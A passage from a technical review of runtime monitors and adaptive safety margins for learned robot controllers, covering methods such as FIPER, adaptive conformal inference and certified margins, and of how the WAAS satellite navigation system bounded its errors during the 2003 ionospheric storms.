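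In a second simulation, a four-legged robot faced a cube in fog after its network had trained on spheres in clear scenes. It collided in 97 of 100 runs without a margin and in none with ATOM-CBF. The robot had no goal to reach, so the test does not show whether it could still do useful work with the margin. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) requires a correction to interfere as little as possible, because a robot that always brakes is trivially safe. Neither ATOM-CBF experiment included a fixed margin for comparison, so they show that a margin helps, but not that an adaptive one is better than a constant one of similar average size.

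### Predicting that a robot will fail its task

Some learned robot policies produce actions directly from camera images, without a position estimate whose error could be bounded. Whether the robot completes its task is known only at the end. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, which tries to predict failure during the attempt. It raises an alarm only if both the observations are unfamiliar and the planned actions are uncertain.

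For FIPER's first signal, a network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on observations from successful runs. Its error measures novelty because it copies well on similar observations and badly on others. For the second signal, the policy generates many possible action sequences from the same observation, and FIPER measures their entropy, or how widely they scatter over possible movements. Variance would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right has a high variance even if both plans are sound, whereas its entropy stays low as long as the plans form two tight groups. FIPER sums both signals over a short window so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm.

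Römer and colleagues set the thresholds from 50 successful runs of each of three simulated tasks and ten successful runs of each of two real tasks, folding a rope and pushing a chair. The next table gives average results for several ways of combining the signals. "Band" and "varying" thresholds both change during a run. Detection time is a fraction of the time allowed for the task.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms among successes | Detection time |
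|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Varying | 92% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both signals | Band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both signals | Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either signal | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

The first row is the recommended version. If a robot fails in one run in ten, 1,000 runs would produce 92 correct alarms and 315 false ones. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only pauses the robot, but not if it ends the task.

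Two of the four baselines measured unusual observations, one measured unreliable actions, and one measured inconsistency between successive plans. Römer and colleagues scored each method by averaging its detection rate and the share of successes that raised no alarm. FIPER scored 78%, and the baselines scored 61% to 69%. On each simulated task, at least one baseline matched or slightly beat FIPER, so FIPER's lead came mainly from the two real tasks, which had only ten calibration runs each. The researchers chose each method's window and threshold type by its performance across the same tasks, so all the rates are probably somewhat optimistic.

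The average detection time counts only failures that the monitor caught, so a monitor that catches only the obvious failures can look fast. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), which studies monitors for robot policies that follow language instructions, uses the same kind of average.

FIPER's theorem bounds the false-alarm rate on successful runs under familiar conditions for the band and constant thresholds, but not for the recommended varying threshold. With ten calibration runs, no finite conformal threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in eleven. The theorem does not bound the rate of missed failures, because the calibration data contain no failures. The aircraft monitor uses recorded faults to bound its rate of missed faults, but it does not bound false alarms.

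Requiring both signals reduces false alarms but misses some failures. Sentinel, an earlier monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), instead raises an alarm if either successive action plans are inconsistent or a vision-language model classifies the task as not progressing. On a box-closing task, it detected every failure, with false alarms in 13% of successful runs. The vision-language model needed video. From a single image, it could not detect whether the robot had closed the lids, and it raised many false alarms.

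### When the monitor fails with the system

All these monitors are calibrated on past data. The aircraft's threshold depends on past faults, ATOM-CBF's ratio on familiar measurements, and FIPER's thresholds on past successes. Ruchkin and colleagues adjust their probability estimates using labelled examples. A change that makes the position estimate unreliable can therefore make the monitor unreliable too. A second monitor to check the first would also need calibration.

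Suppose perception faults occur in 1% of runs and the monitor misses 10% of them, so 0.1% of runs contain a fault without a timely alarm. If a new kind of glare confuses the camera network but the autoencoder still reconstructs the images well, the monitor might miss 80% of the resulting faults. At the same fault rate, missed faults would rise to 0.8% of runs while the number of alarms would fall, so operators who judged the system by its alarms would think it had improved.

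The total variation term in the aircraft bound represents this problem but does not solve it. If 30% of new faults are of a kind that never occurred during calibration, the term is at least 0.3, and a 10% limit on misses becomes 40% or more. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can bound the term tightly without further assumptions. Iqbal and Kumar add a guard that rejects unfamiliar robots, but they state that it is not guaranteed to detect robots outside the calibration population. On 80 robots with more severe damage, one of their planners, which used the guard, declined 47% of missions, compared with 8% for ordinary damage, and chose unsuitable routes in 3.5%. It worked well there, but the result is only weak evidence of how it would perform with other kinds of damage.

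A measurement that does not depend on the changed condition can partly avoid this circularity. Rain on the lens does not affect the aircraft's wheel encoders, so the fallback still works when the camera fails. However, the simulated encoders were always right. On a real runway, snow could blind the camera and make the braked wheels slip, causing the encoders to understate the speed. The engineer should therefore test the fallback in conditions that could affect both measurements.

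Calibrating a monitor on known failures helps it detect failures of the same kind. An engineer can cause some of these failures on purpose by spraying water on the lens or dimming the lights, then measure how many the monitor catches. The engineer should report the results for each cause separately, because an overall rate can hide a cause that the monitor always misses. Low-risk test movements, like those of the damaged robots, add direct evidence about the machine's current condition.

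Engineers can still use outcomes that arrive late to audit the monitor. An aircraft could store its camera estimates and compare them after each trip with a precise survey of its path. The audit has to include runs without alarms, because those are the runs that contain the missed faults. Suppose an engineer checks 1,000 runs chosen at random and finds 20 with faults, six of which the monitor missed. If the true miss rate were the claimed 10%, six or more misses would occur only about 1% of the time, so the monitor is very probably worse than claimed.

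An audit can reveal a failure only after the outcomes arrive. If they arrive once a month, the aircraft may taxi for weeks with a monitor that no longer works.

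## Changing the margin when evidence arrives

An alarm shows that the current margin may be too small, but not how large the next one should be. The controller has to keep setting margins while engineers look for the cause, and the alarm may be false. The available rules for adjusting the margin differ most in what they do when there are no exceedances. Some narrow the margin after every step without one, while others keep it wide until the data support a smaller margin.

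### Widening after each exceedance

Quantile tracking adjusts the margin directly. The controller compares the latest loss $Y_t$ with the margin $c_t$ and sets

$$c_{t+1} = c_t + \eta\,(\mathbf{1}\{Y_t > c_t\} - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted exceedance rate and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\eta$ at 10 cm, an exceedance widens the margin by 9.5 cm, and any other outcome narrows it by 0.5 cm. The margin stays level on average when one step in twenty is an exceedance.

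Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the level of a conformal bound instead:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \mathbf{1}\{Y_t > c_t\}).$$

The next margin is the $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ quantile of recent losses. With $\eta = 0.01$, an exceedance lowers the level from 5% to 4.05%, so the controller uses the 95.95% quantile instead of the 95%. Until the level reaches zero, the margin cannot exceed the largest of those losses. Six exceedances in a row push the level below zero, and the margin then becomes infinite.

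Both rules bring the long-run exceedance rate to its target whatever the errors look like. For quantile tracking, adding up the updates over $T$ steps with $N$ exceedances gives

$$c_{T+1} - c_1 = \eta\,(N - \alpha T).$$

If losses never exceed 1 m, the margin cannot rise above about 1.1 m or fall noticeably below zero. With a step size of 10 cm, the fraction of steps with an exceedance, $N/T$, must therefore be within 1.1 percentage points of 5% after 1,000 steps. This bound holds without exchangeability, but it does not restrict when the exceedances happen.

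Suppose the robot's errors never exceed 5 cm on dry floors and are always 80 cm on wet ones, and it repeatedly takes 152 dry steps followed by eight wet ones. The margin is 10 cm at the first wet step and grows by 9.5 cm a step, so it is still only 76.5 cm at the eighth. Over the next 152 dry steps it falls from 86 cm back to 10 cm. Eight exceedances in 160 steps is exactly 5%, but the margin is too small on every wet step and up to 17 times as wide as needed on dry ones.

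A larger step size shortens the cluster but makes the margin less stable. With $\eta$ at 1 m, a single exceedance would add 95 cm, and the margin on an ordinary dry floor would swing between almost nothing and about 1 m.

Neither rule works without exceedances. Each keeps narrowing the margin until one occurs. That may be acceptable when an exceedance means a slightly uncomfortable ride, but not when it can mean going over a cliff.

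### Capping the adaptive margin

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses adaptive conformal inference to correct a safety filter that depends on a world model. The world model is a neural network that predicts the latent state that will follow each action. A latent state is a list of numbers that summarises the camera images. Another network gives each latent state a safety value, which is negative if the robot can no longer avoid failure. The filter overrides the planned action when the predicted value is too low. If the world model wrongly predicts that a vase will stay upright, the safety value is wrong too.

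At each step, the method measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one that an encoder infers from the new images. Adaptive conformal inference turns past distances into a radius $q_t$. The filter then searches for the lowest safety value within a distance of

$$\min(q_t,\ q_{\max})$$

from the next prediction, and acts on that value. Without the cap $q_{\max}$, the radius could become infinite. The search would then include latent states that correspond to no physical situation, and the filter might block every action.

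Cao and Bansal set the cap from recorded runs. For a simulated robot arm, they found the distance that each run exceeded in 10% of its steps, then chose a cap at least as large as that distance in 95% of runs. The radius starts at the cap, so the filter is most cautious when it has the least data.

The cap weakens the long-run guarantee. With the settings for the simulated arm, there is at least a 95% probability that the share of steps outside the radius is at most

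$$20\% + 10\% + \frac{17}{T}.$$

This is 47% after 100 steps and about 32% after 1,000. The guarantee also assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, which uncapped adaptive conformal inference does not require. If conditions change so much that most errors exceed the cap, the radius cannot grow enough to cover them. The guarantee applies to prediction errors, not task failures, and Cao and Bansal state that the method does not formally guarantee safety.

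The new filter can catch failures that ensemble disagreement misses because it uses observed prediction errors. In one simulation, a car drove over a slippery patch that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's predictions still agreed, so a filter based on disagreement did not respond and the car hit an obstacle. The measured prediction error rose sharply on the patch, and the new filter steered the car away in time.

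The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions on a real robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images arrived ten steps late, about two thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best competing filter, though the exact size of that advantage is uncertain with so few throws. In simulations with delayed images or the wrong time step, the ensemble filter had fewer failures than theirs but often stalled, and theirs completed the most tasks.

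The encoder infers the latent state from the prediction as well as the images. If the inferred state shares the prediction's mistake, the distance used as the error signal could be too small. The filter also responds only after an error has appeared, which is too late if the first large error causes the accident.

### Trusting the prediction less

A robot that predicts how people will walk can respond to surprises by making its predictions less specific. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do this with one number, $\beta$. Their model gives a person in position $x$ the following probability of making the movement $u$:

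$$P(u\mid x;\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}.$$

$Q$ is highest for movements that lead directly to the person's goal. If $\beta$ is zero, every movement is equally likely, and if it is large, the person almost certainly takes the shortest path. Fisac and colleagues treat $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in its own model. They don't treat it as the person's rationality, as psychologists do, because someone who walks around a puddle the robot can't see is acting rationally.

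The robot keeps a probability $b_t(\beta)$ for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates them after every movement by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\beta) \propto P(u_t\mid x_t;\beta)\,b_t(\beta).$$

Suppose confidence has only two possible values, 3 (high) and 0.1 (low), which are equally likely at first. A person can step towards the goal ($Q=0$), sideways ($Q=-1$) or back ($Q=-2$). These steps have probabilities of 95%, 4.7% and 0.2% under high confidence, and 37%, 33% and 30% under low confidence. After three steps towards the goal, the probability of high confidence is 95%. Two sideways steps then reduce it to 26%. The robot averages the predictions for both values, weighted by their probabilities, so the predicted probability of a sideways step next rises from 6% to 26%.

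Between updates, the method moves the probabilities slightly closer together. This makes older observations count for less, so confidence can recover if the person starts walking predictably again.

The robot rejects any planned position where the predicted probability of a collision exceeds 1%. A flatter prediction normally puts more positions above that limit, which has the same effect as a wider margin. To test this, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. When people walked straight to a known goal, adapting the confidence made little difference. When they went around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the adaptive drone stayed further from them than drones whose confidence was fixed high or low, and it arrived sooner. When they walked to an unknown goal, the drones kept similar distances and the adaptive drone was several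 seconds faster.

Surprisingly, a drone with permanently low confidence came closer to people than the adaptive one, possibly because of probability dilution, described earlier for satellites. The room was 3.66 m square, and it counted as a collision if the drone was inside a 0.3 m square around the person. If the prediction spread evenly over the room, the probability of a collision would be 0.67% at every position, so the 1% limit would allow the drone to fly anywhere. Fisac and colleagues enlarge the square to allow for errors in following the plan, and adding 7 cm to its length and width would bring the probability above 1%. In a room 10 m square, however, the square around the person would have to cover 1 m² to reach 1%. A designer who flattens predictions should therefore also require a minimum distance from the person.

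The 1% limit also applies to each moment, not to the whole flight. The planner uses the highest probability at any single moment as its estimate of the route's risk, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. Ten moments with independent 1% risks would give a total risk of 9.6%. The true total is probably lower, because people move continuously, so the risks at neighbouring moments overlap, and because the drone replans as it flies.

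*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) makes the method fast enough for several people. The robot keeps a joint probability for each combination of confidence and goal, so its confidence can be high for one destination and low for another. A graphics processor simulates 8,192 possible walks in parallel instead of calculating the probability of every position. This gives about 125 predictions a second for one person. Speed matters because a person walking at 1.42 m/s and a robot approaching at 1 m/s close a gap of 24 cm in a tenth of a second.

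In a real room, a wheeled robot moved among up to five people and updated its predictions about them 11 times a second. With two people and a faster planner, it updated them 45 times a second and reached 1.1 m/s. Lu and colleagues report near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and an inaccurate model of how people walk. They also saw people change course because of the robot, an effect the model leaves out. They give no collision or near-miss rates, so the trials show that the method runs in real time but not how safe it is.

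Two of their shortcuts reduce caution. At first the predictions filled most of the free space and made the robot too conservative, so the researchers ruled out fast movements for anyone standing still. That makes the robot slower to allow for someone who suddenly sets off. To combine predictions for several people, they keep the highest probability in each grid cell. If two people each have an 8% chance of being in a cell, the robot uses 8%, although the chance that at least one is there is 15% if they move independently. Their planner penalises positions with a collision probability of 10% or more, so it can fail to penalise a position whose actual risk is above that limit.

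### Handing control to a safe controller

A supervisor can hand control to a safe controller as soon as the model looks unreliable, instead of resizing the margin after each error. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tested this on a drone that learns to fly while in the air.

A simple physics model predicts the drone's vertical acceleration, and a Gaussian process estimates the part the model misses, $d(x)$, which may depend on the drone's state $x$ (its height and speed). The Gaussian process also gives a 95% interval for $d(x)$ in every state. A slower calculation then finds the states from which the drone can avoid the floor and ceiling for every disturbance within these intervals, along with the best control for doing so. The learning controller can take any action inside this safe set, but the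 safe controller takes over at the boundary.

The calculation takes seconds or minutes, so the intervals may be out of date. Between calculations, the supervisor adds new measurements to the Gaussian process and computes the probability that the current disturbance still lies in the old interval from $d_-$ to $d_+$:

$$R(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_+ - m}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_- - m}{s}\right).$$

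Here $m$ and $s$ are the updated mean and standard deviation. The safe controller takes over if this local reliability falls to a chosen threshold, even in the middle of the safe set. It returns control once the reliability recovers.

If the old mean is zero and the standard deviation is 1 m/s², the interval runs from −1.96 to 1.96 m/s² and its reliability is 95%. If new measurements move the mean to 1 m/s² without changing the standard deviation, the reliability of the original interval falls to 83%. At a mean of 2 m/s², it is 48%.

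With a threshold of 90%, the safe controller would take over once the mean had moved by 0.65 m/s², so it would often interrupt for harmless deviations. With a threshold of 50%, it would wait until the mean reached the edge of the interval, when the disturbance is as likely to be outside as inside. A wider original interval, such as 99.9%, would rarely fail the check, but it might leave a safe set so small that the drone could hardly move, or no safe set at all.

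In the first hardware experiment, the learning controller started with all its settings at zero, so the drone began to fall. The safe controller applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. After about 40 seconds of repeated interventions, the learning controller could climb, and after a minute it roughly followed its target path. This experiment tested the safe set with a fixed, cautious interval and the reliability check turned off.

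In the second experiment, the check was on and the drone could recalculate its intervals. After only ten seconds of data, the Gaussian process produced intervals that were too narrow and a safe set that was too large. The measured disturbances soon approached the edges of the intervals, the reliability fell, and the safe controller kept the drone away from the ground. With 20 seconds of data, the drone calculated a better safe set, and there were no further reliability overrides.

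In the third, the researchers switched on a fan near the floor after about 45 seconds. With the reliability check, the drone detected the discrepancy and stayed out of the affected area. Without the check, it hit the ground repeatedly, even though the ordinary safe controller was still active at the boundary. The comparison clearly demonstrates the mechanism, but a handful of flights is too few to show how often it works.

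The guarantee also covers only the next moment, not the whole flight. While the reliability is above the threshold, the safe controller would keep the drone from getting any closer to danger during that moment, with at least that probability. A stronger version would check the intervals at every state on a protective boundary around the danger, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once.

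The reliability figure comes from the same Gaussian process as the interval. The kernel's settings stay fixed between recalculations, so surprising measurements cannot increase the standard deviation. If the kernel is badly wrong, the interval and the check can both be overconfident. The safe controller also relies on the calculation that the supervisor has just flagged as possibly unreliable. This probably did little harm near the floor, because full thrust is the right response to many different disturbances. When a car must either brake or swerve, there may be no such obvious response.

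### Shrinking only after a certificate

Trakas and colleagues reverse the default of quantile tracking. Their controller starts with a maximum margin $c_{\max}$ that the designers know to be safe and adopts a smaller one only when the data show that the smaller one would have been enough. It can collect these data while using the larger margin. For example, if the margin is 1 m, a loss of 0.4 m shows that 0.5 m would have covered that step.

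For each candidate margin $c$, the controller tests the hypothesis that the exceedance risk has been at least $\alpha$ at every step. The evidence against it is a test supermartingale like those used for monitoring, but here the bets win when no exceedance occurs:

$$E_t(c) = E_{t-1}(c)\,[1 + \lambda(\alpha - Z_t(c))], \qquad E_0(c)=1.$$

$Z_t(c)$ is 1 if the latest loss exceeded $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the stake. In an example from the paper, $\alpha$ is 10% and the stake is 0.5. Each step without an exceedance multiplies the evidence by 1.05, and each exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. To limit the chance of a false certificate to $\delta = 5\%$, the controller waits until the evidence reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if there are no exceedances and about 12 more for each exceedance.

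All candidate margins can share the same 5% error limit. If 0.5 m is enough, so is 0.6 m, and the evidence for the larger margin is never weaker. The chance of falsely certifying any candidate therefore stays below 5%, with no correction for how many are tested.

A certificate means that the exceedance risk was below $\alpha$ at some moment during the test. It does not identify the moment, and the risk may have risen since. In an example with simulated share prices, the test certified a loss limit of 2.3% on day 725, but later the risk of exceeding that limit rose back above the 5% level.

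Before using a certified margin at time $t$, the controller therefore adds an upper bound on how much the risk could have increased since each moment $s$ of the test:

$$L_x\lVert x_t-x_s\rVert + L_u\lVert u_t-u_s\rVert + \Delta_t.$$

These terms allow for changes in the state, the control action (which the smaller margin can itself alter) and the disturbances. If the accepted risk is $\alpha_0$, the largest value of this bound over the test must not exceed $\alpha_0-\alpha$. Otherwise the certificate has expired for the current step, and the controller uses a larger margin with a valid certificate or returns to the maximum margin.

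In the maze simulation below, the researchers assume that changes in the disturbances can raise the risk by at most 0.05 percentage points per step. If $\alpha_0$ is 30% and $\alpha$ is 25%, most versions of their method can use a certificate for at most 100 steps (20 seconds) after its test began. The controller therefore starts new tests at regular intervals and runs them in parallel. To keep the total chance of a false certificate below $\delta$, it gives about half of $\delta$ to the first test, 13% to the second, 6% to the third and ever smaller shares to the rest, so later tests need more evidence.

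### Results in the maze

The simulated robot crosses a 9 m square maze with walls and cones. At each step, a random disturbance moves it by up to 1 cm in any direction, so a maximum margin of 1 cm is always enough. The accepted exceedance risk is 30% per step. Trakas and colleagues ran each method 200 times and used the simulator's true disturbance distribution to calculate the exceedance risk at every step.

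The table gives results for $\alpha = 25\%$, $\delta = 20\%$ and a new test every 50 steps. A step that breaks the barrier condition does not necessarily cause a collision. The last column counts runs in which the exceedance risk rose above 30% at least once.

| Method | Average margin, as a share of the maximum | Steps that broke the barrier condition | Runs that broke the risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
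| Adaptive conformal inference | 22% | 15.8% | 99.5% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Certified, tightest bounds on rising risk | 52% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Certified, loosest bounds on rising risk | 97% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Maximum margin throughout | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Quantile tracking and the least cautious certified version used almost the same average margin and crossed the maze in almost the same time, 51.2 and 51.3 seconds. They differed in when they used small margins. Quantile tracking can narrow the margin while the risk is rising if exceedances have been rare enough until then.

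The adaptive methods control only the long-run average, so they are being compared on a standard they were not designed to meet. The breaches by quantile tracking were also fairly mild, as the highest risk in a run averaged 34%. For the certified methods, zero breaches in 200 runs is consistent with a true breach rate of up to 1.5%, far below the 20% that the theorem allows.

The certified versions differ only in how tightly they bound the rise in risk. The loosest uses the same worst-case figures for every candidate, while the tightest uses the shape of nearby obstacles and the size of the candidate margin. Nearly all the reduction in the margin therefore comes from this extra geometric information. Lowering $\alpha$ to 20% makes certificates harder to obtain but leaves twice as much room for the risk to rise. This change reduced the average margin from 97% to 82% of the maximum with the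 loosest bounds, but increased it from 52% to 61% with the tightest.

The practical gain was small in this maze. Halving the margin saved about 5 mm, which let the robot work roughly 2 cm closer to obstacles. It also shortened the trip from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds. The gain would be larger for a machine whose maximum margin takes up much of its working space.

### Testing the two assumptions

The guarantee requires a maximum margin that no loss exceeds and that always leaves the robot a permissible action. The maze was designed to meet both conditions. On a real machine, a maximum large enough for every disturbance may leave no way through a narrow gap, while a smaller one may be unsafe. The theorem assumes there is no risk of a loss above the maximum, and the tests for smaller candidates do not check this. A single loss above the maximum disproves the assumption, so engineers should treat any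 such loss as an alarm.

The bounds on rising risk are harder to justify. The maze calculation uses the exact obstacle geometry, disturbances that are equally likely in every direction, and a known limit on how fast their distribution changes. The robot performed better when Trakas and colleagues tried smaller bounds, but they warn that the guarantee no longer applies if the true risk can rise faster than the bounds allow. A fan, a burst of rain or a broken wheel can change the disturbances within a single step.

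The method has no direct defence against such a jump, because exceedances that occur after certification do not cancel a certificate. With the settings in the table, a candidate can receive a certificate after 14 steps without an exceedance. If the risk then jumps to 60%, in the versions with the 100-step limit the controller may keep using the failed margin for another 86 steps, or 17 seconds.

The approach also becomes much harder at the low risk levels required for dangerous machines. Certifying that the risk is below 25% with $\delta = 5\%$ takes at least 11 steps without an exceedance, but certifying that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. The certificate must also still be valid when the test ends, which limits how fast the risk can rise. The limit is about 0.8 percentage points per step for an accepted risk of 30%, but about one in 12 million per step for an accepted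 risk of one in a thousand. The maximum tolerable drift is roughly proportional to the square of the accepted risk.

A limit on the risk at each step also guarantees little about a whole run. Trakas and colleagues derive a bound on the probability that the robot ever leaves the safe region. With the settings in the table, the bound reaches 100% after 12 steps, or 2.4 seconds. The true probability is much lower because most exceedances do no harm, but the theorem doesn't show how much lower.

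Engineers can reduce the danger of a sudden jump in risk by running an exceedance monitor alongside the certificates. If the accepted risk is 30% and the true risk jumps to 60%, a cumulative-sum monitor with the right stake and a threshold of 100 takes about 24 steps on average to raise the alarm. The alarm should cancel every certificate, return the controller to the maximum margin and restart the tests. If the alarm is false, the robot only loses time.

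## How satellite navigation and power grids check their own error bounds

Aircraft that land by satellite navigation rely on cautious error bounds and fast alarms. The navigation system broadcasts a standard deviation with its corrections, and each aircraft uses it to calculate a bound on its own position error. Monitors on the ground check for signs that the standard deviation is too small. The operator of California's power grid also sets a safety margin from an estimate of its own errors, but its audits take months rather than seconds.

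### Protection levels and alert limits

Integrity is the aviation requirement that a navigation system warn its users in time when they can no longer trust its error bound. The bound is called the protection level, and the aircraft's receiver recomputes it throughout the flight. The alert limit is the largest protection level allowed for a given manoeuvre, and the time to alert is the longest the system may take to issue a warning.

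The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes regular checks of these quantities. Its *Wide-Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2004) lists alert limits of 50 m vertically and 40 m horizontally for the most demanding type of approach, and 556 m horizontally for a simpler approach without vertical guidance. An error counts as hazardously misleading information if it exceeds the protection level and the system takes 6.2 seconds or more to correct it. The system must produce at most four such events in 100 million approaches.

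The pilot never learns the actual error, so the receiver compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the protection level is higher, the approach is unavailable, even if the position is accurate to within a metre.

The vertical protection level is

$$\text{VPL} = 5.33\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2\sigma_i^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$, most of which comes from the broadcast, is the standard deviation of the error in the distance measured to satellite $i$. The factor $s_i$ is how much a one-metre error in that distance changes the calculated height, and it depends on where the satellites are in the sky. With the multiplier 5.33, a normally distributed error has a one in ten million chance of exceeding the bound, or about one in 130 if every true standard deviation is twice the stated one.

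If four satellites have factors of 1.2, 0.9, −0.8 and −1.3 and standard deviations of 2 m each, the height has a standard deviation of 4.3 m. The protection level is 23 m, so the aircraft may continue. If the system raises the last satellite's standard deviation to 10 m, the protection level rises to 72 m and the approach is unavailable. A receiver that tracks more satellites could give the doubtful one less weight.

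### Monitoring the broadcast standard deviation

Some airports have a ground station that helps aircraft land using satellite navigation. The station's receivers stand at surveyed points, so it can compare measured distances to the satellites with the true ones and broadcast corrections to approaching aircraft. It also broadcasts a standard deviation for the errors that remain in the corrections. Reflected signals or a receiver fault can make those errors larger than stated or shift their average away from zero.

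A sigma monitor checks the stated standard deviation while the system runs. It compares the corrections from the different receivers, so it cannot detect an error that all of them share. It can either estimate the standard deviation directly from a window of recent errors or use the cumulative-sum test described earlier. Engineers often start the cumulative sum partway to the alarm threshold, a method called fast initial response, so that the test detects a fault sooner if the fault is present from the beginning.

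Direct estimation detects small violations sooner than the cumulative sum does, but it is slower to detect large ones, which are a greater threat to aircraft. For shifts in the average error, the cumulative sum is better at every size.

The cumulative sum can detect a large increase in the standard deviation sooner than the direct estimate but miss a smaller one. Suppose the direct estimate uses the last 100 errors and has a one in ten million chance of a false alarm per window, while the cumulative sum is tuned to detect a doubled standard deviation and has a threshold of ten million. If the true standard deviation triples, the cumulative sum raises the alarm after about eight errors. The direct estimate takes about 13 because its window still contains many errors from before the change. If the true standard deviation is only 30% too large, the cumulative sum tends to shrink and needs an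 unusual run of large errors to reach its threshold, whereas the direct estimate exceeds its threshold in about one window in six.

### How the Wide Area Augmentation System bounds its errors

The Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) provides GPS corrections and error bounds across North America. Reference stations measure GPS signals, and satellites broadcast the results to aircraft. The largest errors come from the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles in the upper atmosphere that delays the signals. *WAAS and the Ionosphere* (2026), a historical review, explains how the system protects users from these errors.

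WAAS treats the ionosphere as a thin shell 350 km above the ground and estimates the signal delay at regularly spaced grid points. Near each point, it fits a plane to the measured delays, so the estimate can slope but not curve. It then broadcasts the estimated delay and a standard deviation for its error.

A chi-square test checks whether the measurements fit the plane. With 30 measurements and three fitted parameters, the sum of the squared normalised residuals should average 27 and exceed 55.5 in only one fit in a thousand. A pass does not prove that the stated errors are right, because even if the true errors were 2.4 times as large as stated, about one fit in a thousand would still pass. Multiplying the standard deviation by 2.4 would cover that case, and WAAS inflates the standard deviation for this reason.

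The test also needs measurements inside the disturbance. A disturbance a few hundred kilometres wide can lie between the measured signal paths, in which case the measurements fit the plane well and the estimate is still wrong for an aircraft nearby. WAAS therefore adds a second variance:

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma^2_{\text{well sampled}} + \sigma^2_{\text{undersampled}}.$$

Engineers take the second term from tables of the worst errors in past storms. When a past error $e$ was larger than 5.33 inflated standard deviations $\tilde\sigma$, they calculate the extra variance that would have covered it:

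$$\sigma^2_{\text{undersampled}} = \left(\frac{e}{5.33}\right)^2 - \tilde\sigma^2.$$

For an error of 10 m and an inflated standard deviation of 1 m, the extra standard deviation is 1.6 m. The combined value is 1.88 m, and 5.33 times that equals the 10 m error. The tables keep the largest value for each arrangement of measurements, and the values grow as the measurements become sparser or lie more to one side of the grid point.

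Some disturbances are too severe for a wider bound to cover. If a local irregularity detector or the extreme storm detector triggers, WAAS marks the affected grid points as not monitored and stops broadcasting usable corrections for them. A moderate storm detector determines which table applies.

### The storms of October and November 2003

WAAS entered service on 10 July 2003, and two large ionospheric storms tested it within five months. According to the FAA, vertically guided approaches were unavailable throughout the service area for about 15 hours from 17:00 GMT on 29 October. They became available again for 11 hours, then were unavailable for another 11.3 hours. The storm of 20 to 22 November had similar effects and cut availability to about half the day in many places. Approaches without vertical guidance remained available throughout both storms because their 556 m limit allowed much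 larger protection levels.

No error exceeded its protection level at any of the 29 sites in the FAA's integrity table. During the storms, the 95% error rose to 15 m at many sites, compared with 1 to 3 m over the whole quarter, and some sites had spikes above 50 m. The system had already raised the protection levels by then. The FAA also reports a safety index for each site, which is the required multiplier (5.33 vertically) divided by the largest normalised error. The lowest index was 2.22, at Oakland, where the largest normalised vertical error was 2.4 stated standard deviations.

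The largest observed error is surprisingly small. Oakland supplied 7.9 million one-second samples, and even if only one sample per hour were independent, a calibrated normal distribution would typically produce a largest error of about 3.6 standard deviations. The stated uncertainty was therefore larger than the errors warranted, as its designers intended.

The caution reduced availability. The requirement allows 5.5 interruptions per 100,000 approach-length segments of 150 seconds, but every site except Prescott had between 74 and 756. The system met its integrity target but missed its continuity target by a factor of at least 13 at those sites.

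The table has some gaps. Prescott had the best safety index and the best availability, but maintenance kept its receiver out of the data during both storms. Anderson's receiver missed the October storm. The integrity table lists Anderson twice and omits Washington, DC, which is in the list of evaluated sites. These omissions do not suggest that a bound failed, but a site's clean record cannot show whether its bounds held during a storm that its receiver did not record.

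The bounds on individual measurements were less conservative than the bound on position. At Minneapolis, one satellite's distance error stayed within its 99.9% bound only 99.88% of the time. This shortfall did not cause a position error larger than the protection level.

### What changed after the storms

The original tables of undersampled disturbances used data from January 2000 to March 2001, so the 2003 storms tested them on new data. WAAS engineers have updated the tables six times since then, most recently in the version fielded in 2023. The first update extended the storm record to January 2005 and removed an extra safety factor of 1.1 that the designers had chosen arbitrarily.

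To obtain reliable values for past delays, engineers compare three receivers at each station and discard measurements that disagree too much. They also discard short or broken signal records. These rules remove faulty data, but they can also remove evidence of the largest errors, because signals are most likely to break up during a storm. Much of the later work went into recovering data that earlier processing had discarded.

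An engineer who sets a margin from past errors should examine the discarded cases as well as the ones that remain. *WAAS and the Ionosphere* describes several cases in which data had been left out. The processing used for the first update kept 30% more data on average and recovered critical measurements from disturbed periods. Engineers then found that a software error had omitted data on six dates after a new satellite joined GPS. In 2011, they relaxed the editing rules again to keep more storm data, but the tables built from those data did not enter service until the 2018 release.

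### California's ramping reserve

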